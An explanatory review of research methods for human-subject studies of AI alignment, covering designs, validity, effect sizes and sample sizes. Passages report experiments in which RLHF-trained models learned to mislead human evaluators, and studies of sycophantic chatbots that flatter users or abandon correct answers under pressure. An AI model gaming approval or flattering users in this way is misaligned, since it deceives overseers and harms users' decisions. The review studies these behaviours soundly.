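# Methodological Rigour in Human-Subject Studies of AI Alignment and Human-AI Interaction

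## What studies with human participants claim about AI behaviour

In a human-subject study of an AI system, people use the system, work alongside it or judge its output, while researchers record what they do and report. These studies provide evidence about alignment, meaning how far a system behaves as its users or developers intend, and about related qualities such as helpfulness. Researchers ask people whether an assistant understood what they wanted because this is harder to score automatically than an arithmetic answer.

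Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who run human uplift studies, one type of study with human participants. Their paper, *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, reports that governments and AI developers increasingly use the findings in decisions about safety and deployment.

### Three kinds of study

In many studies, people use an assistant and then rate it. *CollabLLM* (2025), which presents a language model trained to draw out what its user wants, includes a typical example. In it, 201 workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a document with one of three assistants, without being told which. They rated the conversation from 1 to 10 after every three turns, then rated the document and the whole interaction at the end. Other studies of this kind are much smaller. For *CollabBench* (2026), 15 people each worked with three versions of one model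 and completed five questionnaire items on helpfulness, trust and empathy after each.

Another design compares how well people perform a task with and without AI. Policy specialists call this a human uplift study, whether or not the AI improves performance. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be involved and what the patient should do. Some participants worked with one of three language models from 2024. The others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but this test could not show how well they would work with participants. In conversations with participants, the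 models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Participants using the models included one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the group without an assigned chatbot.

People can also judge AI output. Some studies test how well they supervise a model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports experiments in which human judges assess answers with access to the output of an AI that they know is usually but not always right. In other cases, human verdicts are used to check an automatic judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, notes that developers usually justify such a judge by reporting how often it agrees with human raters. If those raters favour long answers over correct ones, a judge that agrees with them will do so too.

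### From a participant's answer to a claim about the system

Suppose a participant finishes a session, reads the statement "It understood what I wanted" and marks 6 out of 7. Other participants do much the same, and the researchers conclude that the assistant is aligned with its users. That conclusion needs all of the following to be true:

1. The participants felt understood, and their marks report that feeling.
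2. Something the assistant did produced the feeling.
3. What the assistant did amounts to understanding the users' intentions, and not to something that merely feels similar.
4. An assistant that understands an intention also acts on it, including where the user cannot check.
5. The assistant would do the same for other people and other tasks.

Each of these is somewhat plausible, but any of them can fail. Participants sometimes give high ratings out of politeness or because the researcher seems to want them. They can feel understood because they expected a clever machine, or because the task had become easier by the time they reached this assistant. A fluent summary of their request can also make them feel understood, even if the assistant then ignores half of it.

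A puzzle experiment gives an unusually clean view of the gap between impression and machinery. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, had people solve Rush Hour, a sliding-block game in which the player clears a path for a red car. The "AI" was a breadth-first search, a standard procedure that explores possible moves until it finds the shortest solution. It holds no representation of the user at all. In the Button condition participants asked for help by clicking. In the Timer condition help arrived after a stretch of inactivity whose length the participants had set themselves. One Timer participant liked that the AI "stepped in when I was stuck". A Button participant suspected that it "would choose incorrect moves on purpose". Both were presumably sincere. But the helpful intervention was a countdown, and the suspected sabotage came from a program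 that always follows a shortest route. (Luo and colleagues draw no conclusion about understanding from these remarks; their interest is in how the delivery of help shapes the user's experience.)

The experiment also shows why it matters what participants are rating. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a template for planning and documenting evaluations, distinguishes the model from the system, which also includes the interface and the logic connecting it to the model. Participants use the whole system, so their ratings can support a claim about the model only if the interface stays the same across conditions.

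Psychologists know this problem from the case of Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse that appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reacting to subtle cues from the people around him about when to start and stop. Hans did tap out the correct answers, but this did not show that he could do arithmetic.

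### Conditions and comparisons

An average rating of 4.8 out of 7 means little without something to compare it with. The textbook *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) defines an effect as the difference between what happened to people who received a treatment and what would have happened to those same people, at the same time, without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers set up conditions to provide a substitute. A condition is one version of what participants experience, such as working with assistant A, with assistant B or alone.

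In a between-subjects design, each participant goes through only one condition, so researchers compare different people. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) describes a study of this type in which two groups supervised simulated drones, each group with a different assistant, and no participant knew that a second assistant existed. The groups in such a study may differ from the start. Random assignment prevents systematic differences in skill, patience and enthusiasm for technology, but in a small study the groups may still be unbalanced by chance.

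In a within-subjects design, every participant goes through all conditions, so each person is compared with themselves at another time. This removes differences between people from the comparison. In *What Can I Do for You* (2026), 24 people played a virtual-reality game in four modes, with different kinds of help from an AI companion or none. Because time passes and participants learn between modes, the researchers used four orders, with each mode in a different position in each.

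Whether to test each participant in both conditions or use separate groups depends on how the first condition would affect the second. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) timed people on simple tasks such as mental arithmetic, either alone or with a chatbot. They used separate groups because anyone repeating a task would already be familiar with it, so the times would not be comparable.

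### One result in numbers

In the Rush Hour experiment, Luo and colleagues randomly assigned 66 people to Button, Timer and no-help conditions, with 22 in each. Afterwards, the participants who received help rated its quality and sufficiency on a 7-point scale. The Button group averaged 3.80 and the Timer group 4.78.

Whether a one-point difference is large depends on how much the ratings vary. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one person's rating and the group average, was 1.87 for Button and 1.55 for Timer, or about 1.72 when combined. Dividing the difference by 1.72 gives an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.58. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

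Another 44 people would have produced a somewhat different gap. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated so that in repeated studies 95% of such ranges would contain the true difference. Here the range runs from about −0.05 to 2.03 points on a 7-point scale, so the Timer might have no effect or might add about two points.

The p-value here, 0.063, is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the true difference were zero. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this one narrowly misses the threshold. The figure is commonly misread as a 6.3% chance that the two modes are equally good, and missing the threshold does not show that they are equal. A p-value also does not measure the size of a difference. Yu and colleagues obtained almost the same p-value, 0.07, for an 8% time saving, from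 93.7 seconds without AI to 86.2 seconds with it.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Luo and colleagues planned for a large effect, equivalent to a d of 0.9, for which 22 people per group give more than 80% power. If the true effect was 0.58, their chance of a significant result was slightly below 50%, and they would have needed nearly 50 people per group to reach 80% power. A within-subjects design would also have increased precision. If the same 22 people had rated both modes, and the two ratings had correlated at 0.5, the same averages would have given an interval of about 0.2 to 1.8.

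Luo and colleagues conclude that Timer users saw the AI more favourably. They base this on further analyses that adjust for how often people used help (p = 0.040) or how far they got in the puzzles (p = 0.034). These are weaker evidence than the unadjusted comparison, because the mode of help could itself change both.

### Four kinds of validity

A statistically solid result can still fail to support the claim researchers draw from it. In the chapter *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* (2002), Shadish, Cook and Campbell define validity as the approximate truth of an inference and divide it into four kinds, each with its own question. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies this scheme to AI, adds transparency as a fifth principle, and lists ways a study can go wrong. The table pairs each question with examples adapted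 from that list.

| Validity | Question | How a study of AI can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical conclusion | Do condition and outcome vary together, and how strongly? | Researchers test 12 outcomes in 4 subgroups and make no correction for the number of tests |
| Internal | Did the condition cause the difference? | The provider updates the model halfway through, or people in the no-AI group open a chatbot anyway |
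| Construct | Do the people, tasks and measures stand for the ideas in the conclusion? | One group gets AI plus training, and the researchers credit the AI alone |
| External | Would the effect hold for other people, settings, treatments and measures? | Crowdworkers with long experience of online experiments stand in for an entire workforce |

In the statistical example, comparing twelve outcomes in four subgroups takes 48 tests. At the 5% level, these would produce two or three significant results on average even if the AI had no effect.

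The rating item "It understood what I wanted" mainly raises questions of construct validity, namely whether the rating measures understanding and whether understanding indicates alignment. What caused participants to feel understood is a question of internal validity, and whether the result generalises to other users and tasks is one of external validity.

Shadish and colleagues treat validity as a property of inferences, not designs. Randomisation alone therefore does not make an experiment valid. For instance, if more people drop out of one group than another, the groups may no longer be comparable. An experiment can also support one conclusion well and another badly. The medical study by Bean and colleagues is strong evidence that three models from 2024 did not help its participants identify conditions in the scenarios tested, but much weaker evidence about the more capable models that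 followed. With limited resources, strengthening one of the four kinds of validity can weaken another. A more varied group of participants makes results easier to generalise, but their answers vary more, so an effect is harder to detect.

### Random error and bias

Random error can push the average up or down by chance, depending on who signed up, who slept badly and who clicked 5 when 6 would have done as well. Adding participants reduces it slowly, because quadrupling the sample only halves the width of the confidence interval. In the Rush Hour example, the margin was about one point either way with 22 people per group. It would be about half a point with 88 per group and about a tenth of a point with 2,200.

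Bias pushes a result in one direction, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. If Timer users had rated the help half a point too high merely because automatic help was new, the researchers would have measured that inflated difference very precisely with 2,200 people per group. A narrow interval around the wrong number is arguably worse than a wide one, because it makes readers more confident in that number.

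A possible bias does not automatically invalidate a finding. Shadish and colleagues recommend asking how the bias would arise in this particular study, whether it is plausible and not merely possible, and whether it would push the result in the same direction as the reported effect. The direction is easy to get wrong. Participants who know they are in the group without AI may lose heart and make less effort, which makes the AI look better than it is, or they may try harder to prove they can manage without it, which makes the AI look worse. If a study finds a benefit despite a likely bias against it, the case for the benefit is stronger.

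Five weaknesses deserve particular attention in studies that test an AI assistant. A study may have few participants. Its ratings may be retrospective, meaning that people give them from memory after the experience has ended, sometimes for many trials at once. It may lack blinding, so that participants, experimenters, raters or analysts know which condition they are dealing with. Researchers may not control for the order of conditions and practice effects, or may not report how they handled them. Finally, ratings may show a ceiling effect, where so many answers are at the top of the scale that a better assistant has no room to score higher.

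## Choosing a measure of aligned behaviour

Researchers cannot measure alignment directly, so they record something else, such as a rating or a test score, and argue that it stands in for alignment. Ma and colleagues group the possible measures by three design goals: effectiveness (users reach their goals accurately and without bad side effects), efficiency (they spend little time and effort) and satisfaction (they feel good about using the system). They also warn that designing for one of these goals can harm another. A claim that an assistant is "aligned", or simply "better", tends to conflate all three, even if the study measured only one.

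The table lists eight common measures and what each would miss.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpfulness | The user's score for an answer or a session | Errors that the user cannot see |
| Perceived understanding of intentions | Agreement with a statement such as "It understood what I wanted" | An assistant that restates the request well and then does something else |
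| Trust | Ratings of the assistant's reliability and integrity | Whether the assistant deserves the trust |
| Preference between two systems | Which of two assistants the user picks | Faults that both share, and whether either is any good |
| Task performance | The score or speed of a person working with the assistant | Anything the user wanted that the task does not score |
| User effort | Time, messages, corrections or reported workload | Whether the effort was worthwhile, since checking an answer also takes effort |
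| Correctness of the final decision | The share of users who end up with the right answer | Decisions that have no right answer |
| Later wellbeing | Questionnaires on mood or loneliness, weeks afterwards | Effects too small to show among everything else that happens in those weeks |

Helpfulness, perceived understanding, trust and preference depend on the user's opinion, while performance and correctness need an external standard. Effort can be measured either way, because researchers can time people or ask them how hard they worked, and the results may differ.

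Several experiments have measured both approval and some kind of benefit and found that the two diverged. The choice of measure therefore matters, even though the measures sometimes rise and fall together.

### Approval without correctness

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developers adjust the first model until the second gives its outputs high scores. If people approve of certain wrong answers, the training rewards those answers too.

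*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models learn to mislead people under ordinary training, when nobody is trying to make them deceptive. In one task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, after reading the model's argument for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and none of them saw the same question twice.

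The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a score based on the general preferences of visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, who chose between pairs of chatbot answers. The other used a score based on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

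| Task and training score | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely moved in any of the three. A developer who looked only at approval would have seen a better model each time.

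Guessing between two answers gives an error rate of 50%. The freelancers were therefore poor judges even before the training, and in one case their error rate was above 50% afterwards. The programming result is also less surprising than it looks, because the researchers had seen their evaluators rely on a few simple tests and built the training score to imitate that habit. The result with the Chatbot Arena score is harder to dismiss, since nobody designed that score around these evaluators. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the models improved, and they misled people far less often.

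The models were small even for 2024, so we can infer little about current systems from the percentages. But the mechanism carries over. Once a developer optimises for a rating, the rating becomes worse evidence of whatever it used to indicate. Since then, much of the research has turned from hired judges to ordinary users and focused on one way of winning their approval.

### Flattery and its effects on users

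Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to agree with its users, flatter them or take their side when it should not. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three preregistered experiments on it with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the verdict. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

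In the live conversations, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 0.46 points higher for quality on a 7-point scale, trusted it more, and were 0.61 points more willing to use it again. They also became about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had talked to the sycophantic version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

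It is unclear how much of this effect is harm. In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that one version of the live chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral version, so the half-point difference is between people who were told they were right and people who were told they were wrong, and either message could have changed their answers. Being less willing to apologise is also a loss only if an apology was due. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had at least judged who was at fault, but the real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous and the researchers had only one side of the story.

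*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model: one told to put accuracy first, one told to flatter mildly, one told to flatter strongly, and a neutral one given no special instructions. After a user had repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still had the right answer on 81.9% of questions, the neutral version on 59.6%, the mildly flattering version on 44.7% and the strongly flattering one on 8.7%.

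Two hundred people then each discussed contested topics, such as a four-day working week, with one version. They gave the accuracy-first version the lowest marks for respect (3.66 out of 5, against 4.47 for the strong flatterer) and satisfaction. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the uninstructed version, which had kept to the right answer 60% of the time, and the strong flatterer, which had done so 9% of the time.

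That failure is striking, but the test was partly unfair. The accuracy figures came from a separate set of factual questions, and the question of a four-day week has no correct answer, so participants had little chance to notice the difference. Naveed and Fain point out that the accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, in which case participants rated it lower for its manner, not its honesty. In a second experiment, 198 other people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions. On a 0 to 5 scale, the interval for the accuracy-first version's advantage over the uninstructed one ran from −0.13 to 0.18, which rules out a large benefit from the franker feedback, at least for easy emails.

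Participants' confidence can also be misleading. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Those who worked with an ordinary chatbot became more confident over three rounds, but people who saw random sequences that fitted the rule discovered it nearly five times as often. If the experiment had measured only confidence, the chatbot would have appeared to help.

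The largest of these experiments points the other way. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or neither, and made their decision. If flattery entrenches people, those leaning in opposite directions should end up further apart, and 82% of the 249 researchers who predicted the result expected this.

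The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations, although 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. The more sycophantic version had no detectable effect on the gap, and users rated it slightly less useful, by 0.07 points, so the ordinary chatbot did better on both ratings and behaviour. But detecting such a small difference in ratings took about 10,000 conversations, and a study with 30 participants would almost certainly have missed it.

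The results may differ from those of the experiments on personal conflicts because people have less at stake emotionally in a savings decision than in whether they treated a friend badly. Another plausible reason is that Conlon and Schwardmann asked whether extra flattery pleases people who already get plenty of it, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation. The responses people approve of are sometimes also the ones that benefit them, and a researcher cannot assume in advance whether this will be true in a new study.

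### Testing the model without the user

Scoring a model on questions with known answers is objective and doesn't rely on users' opinions, but it measures the model's performance, not what people achieve with it. The medical study by Bean and colleagues found a large gap between the two, and *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) examined the gap question by question.

One study used 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a standard benchmark. It tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and measured how often each question was answered correctly by the model alone, by people alone, and by people with the model. Participants earned ten cents per correct answer. Some used the chatbot from the start, and others had to attempt the question themselves first.

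When the models were tested alone, GPT-4o beat the smaller model by 25 percentage points. When people used them, the lead shrank to 9 points if participants went straight to the chatbot and to 5 if they tried the question first. Someone choosing between the two models for a workplace might well decide differently after seeing these smaller leads. The model's accuracy when tested alone also predicted only moderately well which questions people would get right with its help. The correlation was about 0.45, whereas Chang and colleagues would have expected around 0.9 if the two were the same thing.

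The conversations help explain why. Chang and colleagues examined conversations about questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly by itself but the person working with it got wrong. The model had given the correct answer in only 36% of them. More often, people had asked a different or vaguer question, often leaving out information that the benchmark would have supplied, and received a wrong answer or no clear answer. Users also sometimes caught errors, especially the smaller model's.

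A model that needs a perfectly worded question is arguably worse at serving users' intentions than one that can handle a vague question, and only a test with users shows the difference. But the participants were answering someone else's questions for a small payment, so even this test did not cover the part of alignment that involves working out what a person wants.

### For and against asking the user

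A serious argument for ratings is that often only the user knows the goal. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The question has no correct answer, so a researcher who scored the assistant by how much people gave away would be measuring agreement with the researcher's values rather than the user's.

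People who know their goal may still be unable to tell whether an answer meets it, just as a customer can decide what a program should do but have no idea whether it does it. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied novices solving technical problems with more and less sycophantic chatbots. One participant put a mistaken theory to the less sycophantic chatbot, which contradicted it. The participant went on believing the theory and rated the chatbot's reliability as low. Overall, participants noticed no difference between the two chatbots in helpfulness or reliability. When the sycophantic chatbot failed to offer something, some blamed themselves, thinking they had asked the wrong questions.

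The other argument for ratings is that users' experience matters in itself. An assistant that leaves people feeling belittled has a fault that no test of correctness will reveal. Users disagree, however, about the experience they want. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT in which some users valued its validation and used it as an accessible form of therapy, while others complained that its constant praise made its feedback meaningless.

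This argument seems right, but it only supports a claim about people's experience while they were having it. A month-long experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user and chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment. This benefit faded with repeated use, and questionnaires on loneliness, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing showed no improvement at the end. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, but the advice did not improve their wellbeing, according to that work's title.

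Behavioural measures are useful mainly because a real choice requires the participant to give something up, so politeness has less influence on it, and because researchers can compare it with the choices of people who had no assistant. In the lottery experiment, participants discussed their decision with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. They rated the chatbot far above the human advisers, with effect sizes of about 0.9 for trustworthiness and quality of advice. However, average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Researchers who had only the ratings would have expected the chatbot to have much more influence than the human advisers.

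But behavioural measures can miss things too. From the reported statistics, the chatbot's effect compared with no advice could plausibly lie between about £10 less and £1 more for the charity. That range includes both no influence and a loss of a third of the charity's money. Behaviour also needs interpretation. People who revised emails with Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first assistant added about 15 words, against 7 with the mildly flattering one, which could mean deeper engagement or wasted work. People may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because they have come to depend on it. Even "objective" scores may rest on judgement, as with those emails, which a language model graded.

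On balance, ratings are good evidence of how an assistant feels to use but weak evidence of whether it did what the user wanted. Studies that claim it did should base that claim on an outcome measured separately from the rating, and also report the rating to show any drawbacks the outcome does not include.

### Asking people whether they were manipulated

Ratings are weakest as evidence that an assistant does not manipulate its users. People who are successfully manipulated think they made up their own minds, so the users whom the assistant influenced most may be the least likely to complain.

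A user's report that an assistant did not manipulate them is weak evidence that it didn't. Suppose, for illustration, that one assistant in five is manipulative, and that 90% of people who used an honest assistant report no manipulation, as do 80% of those who used a manipulative one. Such a report then lowers the probability that the assistant is manipulative from 20% to about 18%. If manipulative assistants are also more charming, so that 90% of their users report no manipulation but only 80% of honest assistants' users do, the same report raises the probability to 22%. More participants would not remove this bias. A complaint of manipulation can be mistaken, but it is worth following up because people rarely have a reason to invent one.

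Some evidence suggests that charm works this way. Maier and colleagues found that the more participants thought an adviser had agreed with them and reassured them, the less manipulative they judged it to be (correlations of about −0.4 for both chatbots and humans). Participants whose plans were sound may have been right, since an adviser who endorses a person's existing plan has not changed what that person meant to do. But an adviser can also influence people by talking them out of second thoughts, which is roughly what happened in the experiments on personal conflicts. Participants in those experiments described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one.

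Distrust is not much protection either. In one of those experiments, some participants believed a human had written the reply and others believed an AI had. The second group trusted the writer less, but the reply shifted their judgements about as much.

More specific questions work better. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots on particular behaviours, including uncritical agreement and obsequiousness, and their ratings differed greatly between high-sycophancy and low-sycophancy chatbots (d = 2.32). So people can often describe how a chatbot behaved, at least when the contrast is strong. It is harder for them to say how it influenced them, because they would have to know what they would have decided without it.

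A control group supplies that information. To test for manipulation, researchers can give an assistant a hidden aim, such as selling one of several products, and check whether users choose that product more often than people who decided alone. Afterwards they can reveal the aim and ask whether participants stand by their choice. This is also a rating, but participants give it knowing what the assistant was trying to do.

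### A procedure for choosing

The steps below use an invented example. A developer believes that assistant A, which asks questions before it acts, serves people's intentions better than assistant B, which starts immediately.

1. Write the claim in one sentence, naming the users, the task and the comparison. "A is more aligned" will not do. "When adults plan a weekend trip, plans made with A meet more of their requirements than plans made with B" will.
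2. Name an observation that would refute it. Here, it would be that plans made with A meet no more requirements than plans made with B. If no possible result would count against the claim, the measure is wrong or the claim is too vague.
3. Choose one primary outcome, the one on which the claim will stand or fall. With eight measures to pick from, a success by chance becomes much more likely.
4. Pair it with a measure of the other kind, taken from the same people in the same session. If the primary outcome is the share of requirements met, add a rating of how well the assistant understood the user. Ratings from one task and accuracy from another cannot show whether people approved of the errors they met.
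5. Decide beforehand what a disagreement between the two would mean, and how large a difference has to be to matter.

The example also suggests a way round the problem that only the user knows the goal. Before the session, each participant privately writes down what the trip must include and what matters most. Afterwards, raters who do not know which assistant produced a plan check it against the list. The user still sets the goal but no longer has to judge whether the assistant met it. Participants may change their minds for good reasons, for example because the assistant points out that the museum is closed on Mondays, so researchers can let them revise the list at the end and score the plan against both versions. If the revisions drift towards what the assistant offered, researchers should investigate before counting the second score as a success.

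Ratings and plan quality can disagree. If people rate A higher but its plans meet no more requirements, the claim has failed, and the developer may say only that people liked A more. If A's plans are better but people rate it lower, the claim stands, but the developer should report the lower ratings and try to explain them (perhaps the questions were tiresome). If ratings rise while plans get worse, people are approving of something that serves them badly, and training on those ratings would probably make the plans even worse. If the interval for the plans is wide enough to include both a useful gain and a real loss, the study has not shown whether the plans improved, and a high rating cannot show it either.

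## Deciding who takes part and how many

Researchers can calculate before a study how many participants they need for a confidence interval narrow enough to be useful, but most seem to follow their field's custom instead.

### What is usual

Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, reviewed all 465 papers from the 2014 edition of CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. The most common sample size was 12, the median was 18, and 70% of the studies had fewer than 30 participants. The median was 77 for online studies and 15 for in-person studies. A small sample does not seem to have counted against a paper. In-person studies averaged 11 participants in papers that won a best-paper award and 18 in papers that did not.

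Using twelve participants is partly a rule of thumb. *Argus* (Wang, Eiselmayer and colleagues, 2020) lists "at least 12" among the conventions that researchers use instead of a power analysis, which calculates how many people are needed to detect an effect of a chosen size. Twelve is divisible by two, three, four and six, which makes it easier to balance the order of conditions but has nothing to do with how precise the result will be. Power analyses are rare, and *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier count in which only 5 of 519 experimental papers at CHI had used one.

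Research on explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people, is not much better. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman reviewed 220 papers with user studies from 2012 to 2022. Of these, 88% gave no reason for their sample size, and 68% drew a conclusion about people or users in general. The second figure somewhat overstates the problem, since one such sentence was enough for a paper to count. Ideally, papers with broader conclusions would have larger samples, but Peters and Carman did not detect a difference.

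Whether these samples are too small depends on the size of the effects researchers are looking for. Ortloff and colleagues searched 1,692 quantitative CHI papers from 2019 to 2023, using a language model to extract the statistics, and found usable effect sizes in 599 of them. In a hand-checked sample, the model missed about a third of the effect sizes but reported none that weren't in the papers. In between-subjects studies, a typical effect was d = 0.44 and the median sample was 50 people. In within-subjects studies, a typical effect was d = 0.52 and the median sample was 28.5. A study with two groups of 25 has about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.44, so a typical between-subjects study at CHI would usually miss a typical effect. The true chance is probably lower, because published effects tend to be larger than real ones.

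### When a small sample is enough

The best-known justification for running a small study comes from usability testing, where the aim is to find problems rather than measure them. If a button confuses 30% of users, a test with five participants has an 83% chance of including at least one person it confuses. The expert recommendations that Caine collected range from about 4 people, for think-aloud sessions, to about 10.

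A small sample can be enough to find a fault, but not to show that there is none. If a developer reports that none of 12 participants saw an assistant ignore an instruction, the share of users who would see this could still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence.

Some suitable participants, such as surgeons and astronauts, are hard to recruit. Caine recommends that researchers then report both the sample size from the power analysis and the number of people they could get, and explain the gap. Ten surgeons may well teach us more about a surgical assistant than 200 students would, but an estimate from a small sample is still imprecise, even when scarcity explains the sample's size.

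A small sample is also enough if the effect is very large. Five people per group would have given *The Social Sycophancy Scale* nearly a 90% chance of detecting the difference between its chatbots (d = 2.32). Few comparisons between two versions of an assistant produce a difference that large. In Conlon and Schwardmann's usefulness ratings, for example, the difference was tiny.

Caine also objects to reviewers who reject a paper because its sample is "too small", as if a study became valid at a certain size. That objection seems fair, so reviewers should probably say what the sample is too small for.

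### Working out the number

A power analysis connects the sample size, the effect size, the significance threshold and the power, so that fixing any three gives the fourth. The usual choices are a two-sided threshold of 5% and a power of 80%. Two approximations are then good enough for planning:

- With separate groups, each group needs about 16/d² people.
- If everyone goes through both conditions, the study needs about 8/d² + 2 people in total.

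For d = 0.5, this gives 64 people per group, or 128 in total, compared with 34 if each person tries both conditions. The table shows what effects some common sample sizes can detect.

| Sample | Smallest d detected with 80% power | Power if d is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people, both conditions | 0.89 | 35% |
| 16 people, both conditions | 0.75 | 46% |
| 34 people, both conditions | 0.50 | 80% |
| Two groups of 8 | 1.5 | 15% |
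| Two groups of 25 | 0.81 | 41% |
| Two groups of 64 | 0.50 | 80% |

A study with 16 people can detect an effect of d = 0.75 if everyone tries both assistants, but only an effect of d = 1.5 or larger if half try one assistant and half try the other. An effect of 1.5 means that a random person from the better group would score higher than a random person from the other group 86% of the time, and most improvements to an assistant are much smaller than that.

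The effect sizes in the within-subjects rows are the average difference divided by the standard deviation of people's differences. This equals the ordinary d only if each person's two scores correlate at 0.5. The smallest ordinary d that 16 people can detect is 0.47 if the correlation is 0.8, and 0.95 if it is 0.2. Power figures are easy to get wrong. Caine writes that 17 people in a within-subjects experiment have a power of 0.49 to find a large effect, but that figure is for a medium effect of 0.5. For a d of 0.8, the power is about 0.87.

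Choosing d is the hard part. Wang and colleagues warn that a large effect in a small pilot study can be misleading, so it is risky to plan for the effect that such a pilot finds. Suppose a pilot with 10 people per group gives d = 0.94, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 1.9. A researcher who plans for 0.94 will recruit 19 people per group, and if the true effect is 0.3, that study has about a 15% chance of detecting it. Ortloff and colleagues' figures are a better guide to plausible effects, although they describe the figures only as a starting point.

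It is usually better to ask which difference would matter. In the trip-planning example, suppose the number of requirements that a plan meets has a standard deviation of 2, and the developer would switch to assistant A only for a gain of at least one requirement. That is a d of 0.5, so the study needs 64 people per group. If the budget allows only 20 per group, the study can reliably detect a gain of about 1.8 requirements and will probably miss a smaller one. With this quick calculation done beforehand, the developer can let everyone try both assistants, find a less noisy measure, or decide that the study is not worth running. *Argus*, the tool that Wang and colleagues built, simulates such trade-offs from averages in the original units, and lets researchers add fatigue and practice effects to see how much they reduce power.

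Adding participants until the result is significant is a common but invalid way to set the sample size, because each test of the data is another chance of a false positive. If there is no real effect, a researcher who tests at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first p below 0.05 will get a significant result about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

### Why small studies exaggerate

A significant result from a small study is generally less convincing than one from a large study, though people often assume it is especially impressive because the effect had to be strong to show up.

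In a study with two groups of 10, the observed d must be above 0.94 for p to fall below 0.05, whatever the true effect is. If the true effect is 0.3, about one such study in ten will reach significance, and every significant result will overstate the effect at least threefold. Their average d will be about 1.2, four times the true effect. About one in 20 of these significant results will make the worse assistant appear better.

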